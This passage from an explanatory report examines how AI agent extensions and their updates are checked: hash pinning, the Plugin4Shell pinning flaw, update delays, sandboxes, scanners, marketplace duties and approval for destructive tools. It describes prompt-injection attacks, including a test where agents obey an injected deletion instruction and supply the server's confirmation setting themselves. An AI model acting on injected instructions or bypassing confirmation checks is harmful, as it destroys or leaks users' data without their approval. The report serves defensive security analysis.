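How well readers answered a question about leaving the company's e-mail list depended heavily on the first screen of the layered policy they read. 92% answered correctly when the summary gave opt-out instructions, compared with 18% for another policy that had only a link labelled "Web form".

McDonald and colleagues inferred from the wrong answers that few people had gone on to the full policy, though they don't report a count of clicks. But they had seen in earlier tests of the standard report that people rarely opened its expandable sections, so they put everything on one page for this study.

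The participants seem to have stopped at the summary even though they had a question to answer. They also rated the layered policies easier to understand than the other formats (4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.4). A user who sees a tidy list of two capability changes could similarly feel well informed and accept the invoice update.

Even fewer people open a second document under ordinary conditions. For example, only one or two in a thousand software shoppers opened a licence. Expertise may not help much. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a small survey of 144 computer security professionals in the UK, the US and the EU. Fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited.

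A link to two changed sentences is more inviting than a link to a policy of several pages, like those given to participants in McDonald and colleagues' study. The link's label can also show how much there is to read. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would be enough to get users to open the link.

For small updates, the product can avoid the problem by showing the changed sentences on the first screen. A typical update may have only about 70 words of changed instructions, and the two sentences in the invoice example would fit below the new host and argument. The second layer would then hold the surrounding text and the old version for comparison, which fewer users need.

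Long rewrites still need a second layer, which requires a way to choose the lines that appear on the first screen. Lines that remove a question the agent would ask the user would be good candidates, but software may not find them reliably, since Wang and colleagues' sorting program missed most conditional rules.

Stated reasons have a different weakness, which is that the extension's author writes them and can leave out important changes. They do help users judge whether an update fits what the extension is for. An owner who never photographs invoices might ask why the plug-in needs a scanning service. But both reasons in the invoice example are true, and they omit that the agent will stop asking about changed bank details. The 2005 licence study also found that vague information in a short notice could make people feel safer than they should.

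A product could reduce this risk by requiring the author to state what data goes to a new host and when, since a specific statement is harder to fudge than a general reason such as "to improve the service". It should also display the reason as the author's claim, visibly separate from the changes the software found by comparing the two versions. Otherwise a user could easily take "for suppliers that have changed banks" as the product's assurance that the new argument is safe.

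## Which checks do not depend on the user's judgement?

Even a good prompt leaves the user to judge an update in a few seconds, but software and other people can do some of the checking. Software can detect whether anything changed and block an extension from accessing files and hosts the user never allowed. A reviewer can read an update once on behalf of thousands of people. Some of these checks leave much more for the user to judge than others.

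### Fingerprints of the approved version

A product can detect any change to an extension without understanding what the extension does. When the user approves a version, the software puts its files through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters, and stores the result. The string works as a fingerprint, because changing even one comma in the files produces a different string. If *H* is the hash function, *v* the approved version and *v*′ the version now on offer, pinning follows this rule:

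- *H*(*v*′) = *H*(*v*): run the extension without asking
- *H*(*v*′) ≠ *H*(*v*): hold the new version back until someone approves it

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes each pin in a plug-in marketplace as a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. Each character has 16 possible values, which gives about 10⁴⁸ possible strings, so two versions won't share a pin by accident.

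A pin would catch all four changes in the invoice update, including the two rewritten sentences that a capability list misses. But it would treat a corrected spelling mistake the same way, and the user would still have to find out what had changed and whether it mattered.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything that can affect the agent. The scanner in the SchemaCaps survey missed a dangerous new argument because it fingerprinted only the tool's description. A fingerprint of a skill's folder doesn't cover the packages that its scripts download or the web pages that its instructions point to. MCP servers on other people's machines are even harder to cover. In an August guide to securing plug-ins, Red Hat (2026) points out that an operator can change what such a server returns without changing the plug-in that connects to it. A client can fingerprint the tool definitions it receives,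 but it has no access to the code behind them.

Many marketplaces set the version pin themselves, so users with automatic updates get the version the marketplace accepted, whether or not they have accepted it.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plug-in but didn't verify that they had installed it. AIR is a security company that sells its own marketplace for agent add-ons, but two of the vendors confirmed the problem by fixing it. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the fixes are in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by then, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without repairing it. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's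 reply that its own site blocks the method, and the researchers' response that Copilot also accepts plug-ins hosted elsewhere. The remedy is for the agent to compare the installed files with the pin and stop if they differ. Only the agent can do this, so users depend on having a recent version of it.

### Delayed fixes and waiting periods

An extension pinned to one version keeps its faults as well as its good behaviour. The user has to notice that a security fix exists and then install it, and people often put off installing updates.

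Two flaws in Claude Code illustrate the risk of updating by hand. Versions before 2.1.163 could leak data if an attacker got text into the model's input. According to GitLab's entry on the flaw, users with automatic updates had already received the fix, while those who update by hand still had to install it. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.179* (2026) dates the version that corrected the pinning fault to June 16, three months before AIR published its findings. When the method became public, people with automatic updates were already protected, but anyone still on a version from May was exposed.

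Automatic updates can also deliver an attack. Root.cz's *Rozšíření Claude Code pro VSCode instalovalo SSH backdoor* describes a compromised release of the official Claude Code extension for VS Code. Version 2.1.313 gave an outsider a way to log in to the user's computer, and version 2.1.314 has since replaced it. The publisher was Anthropic, so trusting the publisher would not have helped.

A waiting period is a compromise between updating at once and staying on an old version. The product installs an update only after it has been public for a set number of days, *w*. If other people discover a harmful version and get it withdrawn after *t* days, a user who waits avoids it if *t* is less than *w*. But every useful fix also arrives *w* days late.

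A user who waited seven days before installing each update would have received Anthropic's June correction on June 23, still twelve weeks before AIR's publication. They would probably also have avoided version 2.1.313 if the store withdrew it within the week. Waiting would have protected them less from the skills.sh campaign, because the altered skills were on the trending list again later in the month.

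Delaying an update is a poor idea when attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes. An exception for urgent fixes seems sensible, but the extension's author shouldn't decide what counts as urgent, since a malicious author would claim urgency to skip the wait. A product could require an advisory from someone else, such as the registry.

Delaying updates also relies on somebody examining the new version in the meantime. If all users waited a week and nobody else examined the update, they would all install it unchecked on the eighth day. Scanners and security researchers can examine a published version before anyone is harmed, so the delay would still help somewhat even if every user waited. Users usually can't delay an update to a remote MCP server, because its operator controls which code runs. A client can hold back a new tool definition, but it can't keep the old code running.

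In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) recommends pinning and verifying plug-ins, and turning off automatic updates where a product's verification is incomplete. This is reasonable advice for users who will check regularly for fixes. For everyone else, a short automatic delay is probably safer than a manual process they will forget about.

### Limits that software enforces

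A plug-in's list of declared hosts is reliable only when a sandbox or network filter blocks every other host. Without that block, the invoice plug-in could mislead the user by declaring only `scan.example.net` while its script contacts another host. The filter works the same way no matter how persuasive the plug-in's instructions are or what the model does. Atlassian's Forge enforces its host lists this way.

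Since version 2.1.160, Claude Code has prompted the user before writing to certain files that can cause code to run later, according to Anthropic (2026). These include the files that a command-line window reads when it opens, settings for the version-control program Git, and configuration files for several programming tools. The prompt appears even in the mode that otherwise accepts file edits automatically, and only a mode that bypasses permissions altogether skips it.

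This protects users who tell the agent to stop asking about edits, probably with their project's files in mind. An edit to a start-up file could let an attacker's program run every time they open a new window. But the user still gets a prompt and has to recognise why the file matters.

Claude Code's sandbox can enforce more without relying on the user. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179* mention `denyRead` and `allowRead` rules, which control the files that sandboxed commands can read. A rule that blocks the folder with saved passwords needs no decision from the user when an update arrives. Before this release, though, a rule covering a very large folder could make the command tool's description so long that the session became unusable on Linux.

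Neither mechanism restricts an individual skill to what it has declared, because skills declare so little. Instead, the user or an administrator sets limits for the agent that apply to every extension. These limits can be so tight that they break useful extensions, or so loose that they permit almost anything.

A permitted host can also pass data to the wrong person, as in the earlier Google Analytics example. The flaw that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163 was of this kind. Nixpkgs security tracker's *Claude Code* (2026) lists it as a leak through a Hugging Face address that Claude Code's web-fetching tool had approved in advance. Anyone can share AI models and data on Hugging Face.

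Enforcement works best for actions that the user would never want. An invoice plug-in doesn't need to read saved passwords, so a sandbox can permanently block it from doing so. But the plug-in does need to make payments, and a sandbox can't distinguish a supplier's new account from a forger's.

### Review by registries and administrators

A registry can examine an extension before listing it so that each user doesn't have to. If it reviews only the first version, however, an author can submit something harmless and change it afterwards. Help Net Security reports that a plug-in AIR built to demonstrate this kind of attack reached more than 26,000 agents before its removal. The registry has to review every update and attach each result to a fingerprint of that version, because otherwise its approval, like a user's, applies only to the extension's name.

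Workplace administrators can do this for their own organisation and save employees a lot of time. In the middle case of the earlier reading estimate, one person with ten extensions would read for 42 minutes a month. If 200 employees used the same ten extensions and each read every update, they would spend a total of 140 hours a month. One administrator could read the same updates in 42 minutes. Even if the administrator spent a whole day on them, the firm would still save most of the 140 hours.

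An administrator may also know things that the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the new address in the expense-report skill belongs to the accounts department. They are less likely to know how each employee uses a skill, and employees still have to judge whether the new version does their work properly. Administrators can also be slow, as the Atlassian developer complained. Their review gives little protection if the agent then installs a different version from the one they reviewed. The organisations that had reviewed and pinned their plug-ins were relying on the agent to check that the installed version matched the pinned one, and the four coding agents didn't do this.

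### What scanners find

A scanner is a program that searches an extension for signs of danger. It can run on every update before the user hears about it, and repetition doesn't make it less thorough, but it may miss real dangers or flag harmless code.

Huang and colleagues tested two scanners on real changes to skills. They began with 1,156 commits that a language model had classed as security improvements, checked them by hand and kept 876. They then ran Cisco's Skill Scanner and Snyk's Agent Scan on each skill before and after the commit, and compared how many risks each scanner rated high or critical.

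| Scanner | Fewer serious risks | No change | More serious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 133 commits (15.2%) | 633 (72.3%) | 110 (12.5%) |
| Snyk | 95 commits (10.8%) | 717 (81.8%) | 64 (7.3%) |

A scanner's count of serious findings falls only if the skill's author removes a serious risk that the scanner had detected. Repairing a moderate risk, or one the scanner missed, leaves the count unchanged, and a skill with no serious findings before the commit can't improve by this measure. A count that stays the same therefore doesn't necessarily mean that skill authors are bad at fixing security problems, though some probably are.

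The increases are ambiguous for a similar reason. If an author adds the sentence "Never upload the file that contains your passwords", a scanner that looks for mentions of password files might report it as a new danger.

The two scanners' results also differed. Cisco's scanner reported improvements in 38 more commits than Snyk's did, so at least 38 of the improvements it reported did not appear in Snyk's results. The figures therefore reflect both what the skills' authors changed and how the scanners assess risk, and these can't be separated without an independent check of which risks were real. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to improvements that existing scanners can observe. They recommend replaying typical tasks before and after a change to see whether the skill has become less safe.

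A scan that finds no new risks is weak reassurance that an update is safe. Both scanners' counts did not change for most commits, even though the author had changed something related to security, and a harmful edit could presumably leave the counts unchanged too.

Many warnings may be about skills that are not malicious. Trent cites a Snyk study in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, whereas ESET classed about one skill in 300 as malicious. If both rates applied to the same collection, no more than about one in 40 skills with a critical issue would be malicious. Many of the others would have accidental faults, such as a password the author left in a file. These are worth fixing, but someone has to separate them from the attacks, and a user who receives 40 such warnings may stop reading them.

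Both scanners examine skills, so Red Hat seems to overstate the problem when it calls the SKILL.md file the one part of a plug-in with "no automated defense". But ordinary language is certainly hard for them to check. For example, "Use the details on the invoice" contains no command, password or suspicious address. A scanner built on a language model might flag the sentence, but it would have no record of what the firm has agreed with its suppliers.

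### The case for marketplace duties

Registries could do much more than scan. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, imagines a finance team whose invoice extension has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can establish which extension did it, whether that extension had changed since installation, or who else is affected. He argues that a marketplace should be able to answer such questions from its own records, and he proposes six duties:

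- verify who published an extension and keep track of its versions
- state in plain language what the extension can access and do
- restrict risky actions by default
- give users a readable history of what ran, what access it used and what it changed
- be able to disable an extension quickly, so that it actually stops running
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the people who have them

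The best argument for these duties is that users can't perform most of them. No individual can see that a banned publisher has returned under another name, or warn everyone else who installed the same version. After the skills.sh campaign, for instance, people had to remove the copies on their machines by hand, and only those who had heard about the campaign could do so.

Bouzoukas proposes that marketplaces publish what share of their extensions have verified publishers and clear disclosures, and how long they take to disable a bad extension. Consumer-protection agencies could require some of the duties, and governments could write them into contracts when they buy agents for public services.

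He concedes that minimum standards can shut out competitors if compliance becomes a proprietary badge. He thinks this is avoidable because small marketplaces can manage the basic mechanisms, but he doesn't estimate what they would cost. Identity checks would burden hobbyists most, since they can currently publish a useful skill in an afternoon. A full record of an agent's actions is itself sensitive. A marketplace with the power to switch off malicious extensions could also mistakenly switch off one that a business depends on.

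Some of the duties would also need help from the companies that make the agents. A marketplace can't stop a skill on the user's disk from running unless the agent checks with the marketplace first. Publisher verification is also limited, since an outsider may take over a verified author's account. Help Net Security reports AIR's claim that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers, reaching 134,000 agents. Still, the notification duty seems a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent, and users don't have to do anything until something has gone wrong.

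### Approval before destructive actions

Run-time approval relies on the user's judgement, but the product's code determines whether the user sees an approval request. *When Neither Side Confirms*, a November 2026 study, examined this for destructive MCP tools, meaning those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

The researchers paired 269 destructive tools with 41 open-source hosts, the software that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. Of the hosts, 25 were applications and 16 were developer kits. The researchers weighted the tools to reflect how they had sampled them. For each pair, they checked whether anything in the default settings forces a human decision before the tool runs. The prompt for that decision could come from the host, or from the server, either through the host or on the server's own web page.

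Nothing enforced approval in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications, and in 74.9% of pairs with all 41 hosts. The second figure is higher because none of the 16 developer kits has an approval step by default. Their makers leave that step to the programmers who use the kits.

These percentages are shares of possible combinations, so they don't measure how often real users are not asked for approval. They mostly reflect which applications the researchers chose, since 16 of the 25 have no approval step, while others, including VS Code, normally ask for approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure for applications to 47.5%, although the researchers relied on documentation for those seven. Language models did most of the labelling. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58 of them.

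Servers rarely require the user's confirmation when the host doesn't. An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, and most of the rest accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself. In one test, an agent requested a list of the user's notes, and the reply included an instruction to delete an extra note. The server required the setting `confirm=true`, which the instruction didn't mention. Models that attempted the deletion supplied the setting themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts. This kind of safeguard depends on the model's judgement, which an extension's instructions can influence.

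The most effective remedy in the study is for hosts to ask about every tool unless its author has labelled it read-only or non-destructive. This would reduce the unapproved share to 5.4%, both for the applications and for all hosts, but it would also increase needless questions. Among pairs whose tool the researchers' search program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, the share with a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% for the applications and from 19.9% to 82.4% across all 41 hosts. More prompts could deepen habituation, and the study measures only whether a question appears, not whether anyone reads it.

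The remedy is also weak when extensions change, because it relies on labels that the server's author writes, and the study assumes an honest author. An update could relabel a tool that deletes files as "read-only", and the host would stop prompting the user about it. Codex's command-line version already uses such labels as part of deciding whether to prompt. A host could prevent this by including the labels in the tool's fingerprint and continuing to prompt until the user or an administrator accepts the new label.
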